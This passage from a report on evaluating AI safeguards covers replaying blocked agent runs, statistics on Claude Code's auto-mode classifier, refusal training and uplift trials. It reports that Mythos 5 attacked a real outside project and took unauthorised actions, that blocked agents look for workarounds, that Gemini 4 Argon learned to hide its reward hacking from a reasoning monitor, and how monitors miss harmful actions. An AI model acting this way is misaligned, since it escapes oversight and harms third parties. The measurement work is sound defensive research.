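2. Restore it in an isolated environment that cannot reach the internet or the company's live systems, and replace real passwords with dummy ones.
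3. Replace email, payment and other external tools with simulated ones.
4. Repeat some of the steps before the block and check that the tools return what the log recorded.
5. Continue several times with the command allowed and several times with it blocked.
6. Grade the endings by the outcome that the company chose in advance, without telling the graders which decision led to each.
7. Repeat the procedure on runs that the monitor never blocked, and compare the simulated endings with the real ones.

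Running both decisions gives estimates of Y(allow) and Y(block) for the same case. The allowed branches show whether the deletion would have destroyed anything useful, and the blocked branches show whether the agent would have deleted the files another way. Silent running can't show how the agent would respond to a block. The blocked branches can also be compared with the log, which records what the agent did after the actual block. If the real agent gave up but nearly all the simulated ones looked for a workaround, the copy probably differs from the original in some important way.

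Several continuations are necessary because a single one can easily miss a harmful ending. If a fifth of continuations would do harm, a single continuation has an 80% chance of looking safe. With ten continuations, the chance that all of them look safe falls to 11%.

More branches reduce chance variation but do not correct a faulty simulation. Suppose the evaluator plays out all 500 blocked actions and classifies 130 as harmful. The unblocked runs provide a way to correct this number. If the simulation wrongly reports harm in 10% of harmless runs and detects 90% of harmful ones, the true number H satisfies

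0.9H + 0.1(500 − H) = 130,

so H is 100. But the company knows of only 10 executed actions that did harm. Even if the simulation reproduces 9 of those 10, its real detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%, and H from about 89 to 176. The correction also assumes that the simulation is equally accurate for blocked and executed actions. If the company can release some reversible actions at random, their real outcomes provide a better check. The evaluator can then use the simulated results as the predictions in the doubly robust formula.

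### Rerunning a real incident

Evaluators can also use branching to find out why an event happened, by changing one condition and rerunning it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that models had acted against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack an unrelated software project while describing the people involved as simulated.

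Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the model. Agents on long tasks regularly condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from that. The researchers made such a summary just before a key action, added evidence that the target was a real outsider, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI system simulating the tools and no internet access.

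Even with 16 such edits, the model continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs. The researchers could not have distinguished between these explanations using the original event alone, because it happened under only one set of conditions. The replays suggest that giving the model more facts about the target would not have been a sufficient safeguard.

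The replays do not estimate how much damage the original run would have done, because the model started from a summary rather than its full history and the tools gave invented answers. The researchers left one model's results out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. They note that a developer would often put limits on the task in the original instructions, and that a model may treat those limits differently when they appear only in a summary.

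The incident also shows why one replay is not enough. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. An investigator who saw only one of the 43 would probably have seen nothing wrong.

### How replays go wrong

**Simulated tools can give wrong answers.** A simulated file system might accept a deletion that the real one would refuse because the agent lacks permission. The evaluator would count a harm that could not have happened. The simulation might instead report that a folder is empty when the real folder holds customer records, and the agent would move on without doing damage. A learned world model can make the same mistakes.

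Tool failures need their own category. In their agent safety benchmark, Asif and colleagues grade a run as "indeterminate" if a broken tool or an interruption prevents a clear result. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 branches, of which 10 end in harm, 60 end safely and 30 stop because a tool fails. Counting the 30 as safe gives a harm rate of 10%, but the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

Simulation errors become more likely as the continuation gets longer. Waymo simulates only the few seconds after a takeover, and Schwall and colleagues say human behaviour is much harder to model over long periods. An agent may work for hours. If a simulated tool has a 1% chance of giving a seriously misleading answer at each step, and the errors are independent, a 28-step continuation has a 75% chance of avoiding them all, while a 300-step continuation has a 5% chance. Some errors won't matter, and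 an agent may notice and correct others, but one wrong answer can also lead it to take actions it would never have taken in the real run.

Stopping the simulation early avoids some of these errors but misses harms that occur later, and the company in the running example counts harm for seven days after a task ends. The evaluator could report the estimated harm rate at several simulation lengths. If the rate is 15% after 10 steps and 20% after 50, with few tool failures, the later steps add a modest 5 percentage points. If the rate is still rising when the simulation ends, the estimate is only a lower bound on the simulated system's harm rate.

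**Early steps that look harmless.** A step's importance may become clear only much later. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, studied this in an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They removed one document at a time from what the agent had read and reran the rest of the search. About 36% of documents seemed useless on their own but helped the agent later. For example, when asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, the agent needed a passage that named the governor to know whom to look up, even though that passage didn't answer the question.

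The exact percentage is uncertain. The researchers turned off random sampling but could not make the model fully deterministic, so some of the changes after a deletion may be chance differences between runs. The example still shows how a step can matter even when nothing in it looks important.

Harm can develop in the same way. An agent might copy a password into its notes at step 4 and use it to delete a database at step 30. A grader who looks only at the next few steps would call a block at step 4 unnecessary. An evaluator who restores the run at step 29 would start too late, because the agent would already have the password in every branch. Branching from both steps, and running each branch long enough to reach the database, would show how much the early block reduced the risk and whether a later one would have been enough.

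## Judging monitors and classifiers on deployed AI systems

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a monitor much like the one in the running example. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it flags as dangerous or beyond what the user asked for. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions start in this mode by default in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic has published several tests of auto mode, which help fill in different parts of the table that a monitor's log leaves empty.

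### Three tests from March 2026

The classifier uses a fast filter to flag suspicious actions, then a slower step that reasons about each flagged action and decides whether to block it. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports the results of three tests on tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command.

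| Test cases | Result | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 0.4% blocked | False-positive rate |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% let through | False-negative rate |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% let through | False-negative rate for one kind of harm |

The 0.4% figure is a false-positive rate only if all 10,000 calls were harmless, and Anthropic does not explain how anyone checked them. If the company assumed they were all harmless, it counted every correct block as an error. For example, if ten of the calls were dangerous, the classifier would probably have blocked about eight of them, so about eight of its 40 blocks would have been correct.

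The 17% is much less precise. If the classifier missed 9 of the 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval is 9% to 30%. The exact count is unclear because the first stage alone missed 6.6%, which is not a whole number of the 52 actions. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, which would reduce the effect of randomness in the classifier. The interval would still be about as wide, because there would be only 52 different actions. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage and to choose what information the classifier sees, so the classifier may do worse on new actions.

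### Where the 52 actions came from

Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. This search missed any action that an employee approved and nobody questioned afterwards. There may be many of these, since users approved 93% of permission prompts.

The 52 dangerous actions therefore probably include too many that people notice easily. If the classifier tends to overlook the same actions as people do, its true miss rate is higher than 17%. For example, if there were one unnoticed dangerous action for each of the 52, and the classifier missed 40% of the unnoticed ones, its overall miss rate would be about 29%.

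The test also measures how well the classifier recognises unauthorised actions, not how much harm it prevents. It leaves out actions that Anthropic considers low-risk, because these skip the classifier.

### The missing base rate

Neither error rate shows how often a block is correct. That also depends on the base rate r, the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous:

precision = r(1 − FNR) / [r(1 − FNR) + (1 − r)FPR],

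where FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. Anthropic has not published r. The table uses its rates of 17% and 0.4%.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Blocks per 100,000 actions | Correct blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 408 | 8 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 483 | 83 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,226 | 830 | 68% |

The same classifier's blocks could therefore be nearly all mistaken or mostly correct. The invented monitor has the same false-positive rate and a base rate of 110 in 100,000, so its precision is only 20% even though it catches 91% of harmful actions.

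An operator who knows the block rate b can work backwards to the base rate:

r = (b − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

If the classifier blocks 0.5% of actions, r is about 0.12% and precision is about 20%. But these estimates depend on the small difference between the block rate and the false-positive rate, which are both uncertain. With only 40 blocks in Anthropic's test, the false-positive rate could be from about 0.3% to 0.5%, so precision could be from 40% down to zero.

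Precision can be much higher on a benchmark than in deployment, because benchmarks often contain a larger share of harmful cases. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 filters and detectors, using a set of 1,400 user requests of which 1,100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones would have 99.7% precision on this set, but only 9% on live traffic in which one request in 1,000 is harmful. The paper reports detection and false-positive rates, which depend less on the mix of cases. However, it leaves out borderline requests, so false positives may be more common in real use.

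### Dangerous commands that could not run

In March, Anthropic called the 17% miss rate a large improvement for people who skip approvals altogether, but arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) described an experiment on how carefully people check.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. The company then compared their decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

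| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

This design avoids the missing-outcome problem. The researchers chose the commands, so they knew before anyone made a decision that each one was dangerous. Only the displayed text changed, so approving a command did no harm and refusing it hid no outcome. Each case also has a decision from both a person and the classifier.

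The table suggests that adding a typical human reviewer behind the classifier would raise the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer who saw fewer prompts might do better, since testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The experiment does not test how often the classifier blocks commands needlessly, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also used clearly dangerous commands. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Such cases depend on the conversation, so they are harder to create by replacing a command.

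Testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only ten, the 89% would describe the classifier's performance on those ten commands, and the large number of testers would make the figure look more certain than it is.

### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

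Unlike the other tests, this comparison covers actual harm in users' own work, including anything an agent did after a block. But users chose their mode, and someone who works on a live database might keep manual approval because mistakes there can do serious damage. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both modes were equally safe.

Grading only the flagged sessions can also make two equally harmful modes appear to differ. Suppose manual mode and auto mode each have 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of the flagged sessions are harmful. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, perhaps because each block draws attention, the share is 2.4%. This would produce the published gap.

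Some differences could bias the comparison against auto mode. Its sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more chances to do harm in each one. The bias could therefore go either way. Anthropic also does not give the number of sessions, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. The company introduced the new default on most individual and team plans before business plans. If it had chosen at random which accounts to switch first, it could have compared similar users and graded a random sample of all their sessions.

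### When the agent attempts little harm

A monitor can also get credit for the good behaviour of the agent it reviews. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode. If each model faced all 720 attempts, that is two successes in 2,160, so auto mode could hardly have prevented more than two attacks in this test.

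*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a different safeguard. In 288 Claude Code runs with Claude Opus 5.5, the agent never proposed an unauthorised action, so the researchers could not measure how well the safeguard worked. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate of such proposals could be as high as about 1%, which would matter a great deal across millions of tasks.

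Evaluators can supply the missing cases themselves. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but that includes the attacks used to improve it. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original also missed 12% of that set, the improved one missed about 8%. Anthropic warns that these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the miss rate does not apply to ordinary traffic.

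### Blocked text that an evaluator can read

Filters on a model's replies are easier to judge, because the blocked text exists. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used Jev, a model that answers a developer's question with a probability, to screen a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They saved the language model's unfiltered replies to 970 test prompts, so they could calculate what Jev would have blocked under different settings and read that text.

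In one setting, Jev reviewed 79 replies and blocked 13. One researcher read the 13 and judged 7 harmful and 6 safe. This gives a precision of 54%, but with so few replies the 95% interval is 29% to 77%. A second reader might also have classified some of them differently.

The saved replies also show what an input filter would have prevented, which evaluators normally cannot see. In another setting, Jev blocked 722 prompts before they reached the language model. According to the test sets' labels, 698 of these prompts were harmful, a precision of 97%. But the language model would have refused 188 of the 698 anyway and answered the other 510. When the researcher read a random 40 of the model's replies to harmful prompts, 34 contained something harmful. At that rate, about 434 of the 722 blocks, or 60%, prevented a harmful reply. This percentage applies only to these prompts and this model,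 and the filter would prevent fewer harmful replies from a model that refused more prompts.

A filter that stops a reply partway hides the rest of it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained such a filter on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, such as information on chemical weapons. The output classifier checks each reply as the model writes it and can stop it at any point. To read the rest, an evaluator has to let the model finish in isolation.

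Before testing their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues gave their attack prompts to a helpful-only model and discarded those that did not produce a harmful reply. The guarded model blocked 95% of the remaining attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without the classifiers. Discarding the failed prompts matters because many attacks would fail even if nothing blocked them. In a sample of prompts from human testers, only about 16% drew a sufficiently detailed harmful reply from the helpful-only model, so a classifier that blocked the whole sample would have prevented such a reply in only those cases.

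### What a refusal rate measures

Operators often report how much live traffic a filter refuses. For constitutional classifiers, the published figure fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but the two figures measure different things.

The 0.38% is the increase in refusals across 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations when the classifiers were on, or about 19 conversations. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that a newer system flagged during a month of shadow deployment, as reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). *Constitutional Classifiers++* also compared several designs. Its version of the older one refused 0.073% of live traffic and the new one 0.050%, a fall of about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and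 0.036%.

Both figures come from samples of ordinary traffic, which can contain dangerous requests as well as harmless ones. Like the monitor's block count, they do not show how many refusals were needed, so a fall in the rate could mean fewer mistakes or more misses. The shadow deployment did not stop any replies, so reading a random sample of the flagged exchanges would show how many contained dangerous instructions.

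Anthropic concludes too much from a similar figure for auto mode. About 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, which Anthropic calls evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one block, so about 10% of sessions could include a block even if the agents never attempted anything dangerous.

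### A worked evaluation plan

Suppose the monitor in the running example has two stages, as auto mode does, and reviews 100,000 actions in a month. The first stage flags 8,500 of them, and the second blocks 500 of those. An evaluator who has written down the comparison and kept a full log could proceed as follows.

1. Draw a random sample from each of the three groups in the table below. Ask two reviewers to judge every action without knowing which group it came from.
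2. For the blocked actions that they consider unauthorised, restore the saved state and continue the run in a safe copy. If the company can afford to release a few reversible actions at random, check the copies against those results.
3. Test the monitor on matched pairs of dangerous and harmless actions with known answers.
4. Compare the results with the incidents that the company has recorded.
5. Test the next version of the monitor on a random half of accounts.

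| Group | Actions | Sample | Actions represented by each one sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 500 | 200 | 2.5 |
| Flagged by the first stage, then allowed | 8,000 | 400 | 20 |
| Never flagged | 91,500 | 400 | 229 |

The sample of blocked actions gives a good estimate of precision. If reviewers consider 50 of the 200 sampled actions unauthorised, and 40 of those 50 lead to harm in the restored copies, then an estimated 100 of the 500 blocked actions are harmful. Sampling error gives a range of about 79 to 121, so precision is between 16% and 24%, provided that the copies behave like the real system.

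Recall is much harder to estimate from the other two samples. Even if reviewers find no harmful actions in the sample of 400 that the monitor never flagged, the full unflagged group could still contain about 680. They would have to read more than 27,000 actions to lower that limit to 10. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) has a milder form of this problem in its check of a classifier of security rules that people had written for Claude Code. The researchers labelled 60 items from each of three groups, and each item in the largest group represented about 63 others. In one result, precision was 89% (interval 82% to 96%) and recall was 67%, with a much wider interval of 52% to 87%.

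The evaluator therefore needs cases with known answers. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) lists in advance what each task may modify, so the label of an action does not depend on whether the monitor blocks it. *SudoBench* (2026) uses pairs of scenarios in which changing one detail makes a legitimate action illegitimate, so a monitor that blocks everything gets one scenario in each pair wrong. The benchmark leaves out pairs that people could reasonably dispute, so the evaluator should add ambiguous cases and report them separately. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses deliberately ambiguous tasks to stress-test auto mode.

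Suppose the monitor blocks 270 of the 300 dangerous actions in the pairs, a recall of 90%. If it blocked 100 harmful actions during the month, it should have let through about 11, and the company recorded 10. This agreement makes both the recall estimate and the company's count more credible. If recall on the pairs were 60%, about 67 harmful actions should have got through. The evaluator would then have to find out whether dozens of harms went unnoticed or the test cases were harder than real ones.

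When a new version of the monitor is ready, the company can give it to a random half of accounts and keep the present version on the rest, so nobody loses protection. Reviewers should grade a random sample of all sessions, including those that neither version flagged, and the company should investigate reported harm equally thoroughly in both halves. If the new version halves the harm that gets through, the company would need about 68 recorded harms to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recording that many would take nine months at the rate in the running example. A company with a hundred times the traffic would need about three days, plus the week it allows for harm to appear.

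## Judging refusal training

With refusal training, the log contains only the request and the refusal, whereas with a monitor or an output filter it also contains the blocked action or reply. An evaluator therefore needs another way to find out how the model would have answered without the training.

### Two models instead of two decisions

To evaluate a filter, an evaluator can take one reply and compare what happens if the filter passes it with what happens if the filter stops it. With refusal training there is no single reply to hold fixed. The evaluator has to compare the deployed model with another model, usually a helpful-only version. If g is the grade of a reply, such as 1 for real help with something harmful and 0 for anything else, the effect of the training on a request x is

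E[g(helpful-only reply) | x] − E[g(deployed reply) | x].

Each E is an average over many replies to the same request.

Refusal training has no threshold, so the evaluator can't study requests that fell just below one. The company also can't release a random 5% of refused answers, because it has no answers to release. Repeating a borderline request can have a similar effect to random release if the model refuses on most attempts but not all. If it refuses nine times in ten, 50 attempts produce about five answers. But those answers come from the refusal-trained model, which may leave out details that the helpful-only model would include.

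### Answering the refused requests again

Developers already use helpful-only models to find out what a model could do if it didn't refuse. For example, Anthropic used one when it tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns. An evaluator can use the same kind of model to estimate what refusals withhold:

1. Draw a random sample of real requests, along with the conversation before each one. Include some that the model answered, because training can make an answer vaguer without producing a refusal.
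2. Send each request several times to both models in isolation, with the same instructions and tools.
3. Ask experts to judge whether each request was legitimate before they see any replies, since a refusal reveals which model wrote it. Then ask them whether each reply is correct and how easily someone could find the same information elsewhere.
4. Weight each result by the number of real requests it represents.

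Suppose the company in the running example also offers a chat assistant, which refuses 1,000 requests in a month. Of these, 900 are about routine subjects such as medicines and household chemicals, and 100 are about weapons. The evaluator grades a random sample of 100 routine requests and all 100 weapons requests.

| What the refusal withheld | Routine (100 of 900) | Weapons (all 100) | Estimate for all 1,000 |
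|---|---|---|---|
| An answer to a legitimate request | 70 | 20 | 650 |
| A wrong or useless answer to a harmful request | 10 | 30 | 120 |
| A correct but freely available answer to a harmful request | 16 | 26 | 170 |
| Real help with a harmful request | 4 | 24 | 60 |

Each routine request in the sample counts as nine. With these weights, an estimated 6% of refusals withheld real help, compared with 14% without them. The weighted figure is uncertain because 36 of the estimated 60 such refusals come from only four sampled requests. Given sampling error alone, the total could be anywhere from about 35 to 115.

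The categories are less clear in practice because the same question about a toxic cleaning product may come from a safety officer or a poisoner. If the experts think that 95 of 100 people who ask it have a good reason, they could count the refusal as 95% needless instead of choosing one category.

Repeated attempts also matter. If the helpful-only model answers a harmful request correctly in three of ten tries, its average grade is 0.3. Someone who asked ten times would have a 97% chance of getting at least one correct answer, although a novice might not know which answer was correct.

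### Needless refusals and who caused them

Needless refusals can be common on sensitive subjects. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, put legitimate biology questions to four models through their providers' services. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. The questions come from a benchmark for excessive refusal, so the rates don't show how often these models refuse biologists in ordinary use. The rates may also include blocks by the providers' filters as well as refusals by the trained models.

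Mahato shows that an evaluator who looks only at final decisions could credit added checks with distinguishing riskier requests when the provider's own service had already done so. The study used matched requests, some riskier than others, and added further checks after the service. The Opus service alone intervened 55.3 percentage points more often on the riskier requests. Two of the added checks changed this gap by −4.3 and 0 points.

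The same mistake can make refusal training look more useful than it is. If the company's output filter would have caught 50 of the 60 helpful answers anyway, the training withholds only 10 more. The evaluator can check this by running the helpful-only replies through the filter.

An AI grader would make all this cheaper, but Mahato's results are a reason to test it first. Mahato changed answers in known ways, for example by adding or deleting content, and checked whether the graders' scores moved in the right direction. Over 7,200 judgements, none of the graders that scored several criteria together met the standards set in advance. In a follow-up, they did better judging one criterion at a time. An evaluator could therefore ask an AI grader separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is specific enough to use, and have experts check a sample of its grades.

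### From dangerous text to harm

Each of the 60 helpful answers would have led to harm only if somebody had understood it, obtained what it calls for, carried it out and avoided being stopped. The evaluator can't observe any of these steps, but can calculate how likely harm would have to be to justify the refusals. At five minutes each, the 650 needless refusals waste about 54 hours of users' time. If the average harm is as bad as losing 1,000 hours of work, the refusals are justified if each helpful answer had at least about a 1 in 1,100 chance of leading to harm. If it is only as bad as losing two hours, at least 27 of the 60 answers would have to have led to harm.

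Human trials provide some evidence about whether a model's text makes people more able to do a task. Researchers often call the gain from using a model "uplift", but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, they attempted five laboratory tasks that imitate steps in making a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

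This doesn't show that the models were no help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models' users got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect, and even a decrease in the chance of success.

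By a rough calculation, most novices given helpful text by a model would still fail to complete the work. Suppose 60 people like those in the trial attempted the core tasks. At the control group's rate, about four would finish without a model. The researchers' pooled estimate for these tasks is a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), so about five would finish with a model (range three to nine). Real attackers might be more skilled or persistent than these novices, but they would also have to find the laboratory and materials that the trial supplied.

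Models helped much more with computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), where 57 novices worked on written and programming tasks, some for up to 13 hours. With models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (2.63 to 6.87) and outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison.

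*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing effects from written tests with those from laboratories. The gap between the two trials is still a reason not to equate a good written answer with practical ability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hong's participants could use o3 and other leading models, yet both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The researchers suggest that people may learn some manual skills better from a demonstration than from text.

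**Planning an attack.** Trials in which participants write attack plans come closer to misuse, but nobody carries the plans out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an unreleased Amazon model with 527 non-experts. One group planned with the internet, another planned with the model, and a third planned without the model first and then with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

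The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. They found a material improvement for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. A result below the threshold doesn't mean there was no effect, and experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of the biological cases.

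After these results, Amazon added training aimed at the weaknesses and updated its content filter. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This comparison is closer to an evaluation of safeguards than the other trials, because it measures what people achieve before and after a change. But Amazon changed the training and the filter together, so the retest doesn't show how much either contributed. The drop below a threshold could also be small, such as from 11% of the scale to 9%.

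### Trials with and without safeguards

Most of these trials compare a model with the internet, but judging refusal training requires comparing a model that refuses with one that doesn't. Hong and colleagues turned off the safety classifiers around their models, which removes the filters but not the refusal training. Anthropic went further in trials where one group had the internet and another had the internet plus Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues describe the gain as notable and as one reason Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) gives the group size as only 8 to 10, so one unusually good plan could change a group's average considerably.

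A trial that compares people using only the internet with people using a helpful-only model, which has its safeguards removed, measures the most help that refusals could withhold. To measure how much they actually withhold, the trial would need a third group using the deployed model. Suppose plans score an average of 20 with the internet alone, 30 with the deployed model and 50 with the helpful-only model. The helpful-only model adds 30 points, and refusals remove 20 of them. Without the deployed-model group, the trial would give the same result even if refusals removed nothing.

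*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November trial with a different gap, the lack of a group working without a model. Ten novices used Beam, a new model, and ten others used Kimi K3, with five hours to write a plan. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero, and the report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Without that comparison, the trial can't measure what either model added. The low scores limit how much the models could have helped, but only loosely because the groups were so small. One non-zero score in ten is compatible with a true share of non-zero scores as high as 45%.

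Trial results also go out of date quickly. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 2026 trial in which people wrote virology protocols with AI help. They averaged 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, but the improvement is large enough that trials of mid-2025 models are a poor guide to how much help refusals withhold now.

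### People who stop asking or find another way

Replaying requests treats each one as if the user asked once and then stopped. Suppose the 60 requests for real help came from 20 people, and eight of them reworded the request and got the answer from the same model a few messages later. The refusals then withheld help from only 12 people. If six of those 12 got the answer from another company's model, the number falls to six.

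The sample also leaves out people who never asked because they knew the model would refuse. If there were 30 of them, the training could have withheld help from as few as six people, if all 30 found help elsewhere, or as many as 36, if they all gave up. The request log would be the same in either case.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, participants could use several models, and 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting risky biological information despite the safeguards. The figure is self-reported and doesn't show how many participants switched models after a refusal. Still, it suggests that experts should check what other models will answer, as well as what is on the internet, before deciding that a refusal withheld real help.

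The company can measure some of these reactions on low-risk subjects. It could train two versions of the model, one stricter about questions on common medicines, and assign accounts to them at random. Comparing whole accounts over several months would show how often people reword requests or stop using the assistant, though not where they go afterwards. It can't do this for weapons, because the laxer version would help real attackers.

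### When the two models differ in more than refusal

A helpful-only model may be an earlier version from training or a finished model that developers have trained not to refuse. It may be better or worse than the deployed model at answering questions, which the evaluator can check with harmless questions that both models answer. If the deployed model gets 85% of harmless chemistry questions right and the helpful-only model gets 75%, the replay probably understates how much help the refusals prevent. Multiplying the estimate by 85/75 would raise it from 60 to 68, but this adjustment is valid only if the models' accuracy differs by the same ratio on dangerous questions.

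A cleaner comparison would train two copies of one model in the same way, except that only one receives the refusal examples. This costs more, and the evaluator would still have to check what else the examples changed. The examples might make the model more cautious about harmless medical questions, or teach it to avoid certain words without making it less willing to help with harmful requests.

Google found a clear case of training that changed a model's words more than its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related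 to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, an increase in line with those features. It would then have left about 11 shortcuts unmentioned at the start and 46 at the end. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour became more common and harder to detect.

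Google studied a small training run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The silence about shortcuts was therefore probably caused by the penalty rather than by further training alone.

Refusal training differs in that a model that never writes dangerous instructions has withheld them, whatever it could otherwise have written. But a model can learn to refuse requests that look like its training examples and still help with the same task in another form. The evaluator should therefore reword the refused requests, translate them, split them into innocent-looking parts and give them to the model as agent tasks. A test of written refusals alone would have missed the forbidden transfers that Llama 3.1 attempted in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank.

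### Which of the earlier methods still work

Pairing works well because both models can answer the same requests, which removes the variation between requests that would affect a comparison of separate samples. In a long conversation, however, only the first reply after the shared history is directly comparable, as with the first flag in a silent run. The evaluator has to stop there or simulate the rest.

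Expert grading also works, and bounds can show how much the result depends on disputed grades. Suppose the experts disagree about whether 12 of the sampled answers are freely available, and the table above counts all 12 as available. If six are routine and six concern weapons, the 12 represent 6 × 9 + 6 = 60 requests. The number of refusals that withheld real help is then between 60 and 120, before sampling error. If nobody can say how likely an answer is to lead to harm, the bounds on harm start at zero, and the evaluator can only report the break-even rate.

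Reweighting an ordinary refusal log does not show what the model would have said without refusal training. If the model always refuses a certain request, the log contains no answers to weight. If the model refuses it nine times in ten, the evaluator could give each logged answer a weight of 10, but this would only estimate what the deployed model would say if it always answered.

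## Judging AI control protocols when the model may adapt to them

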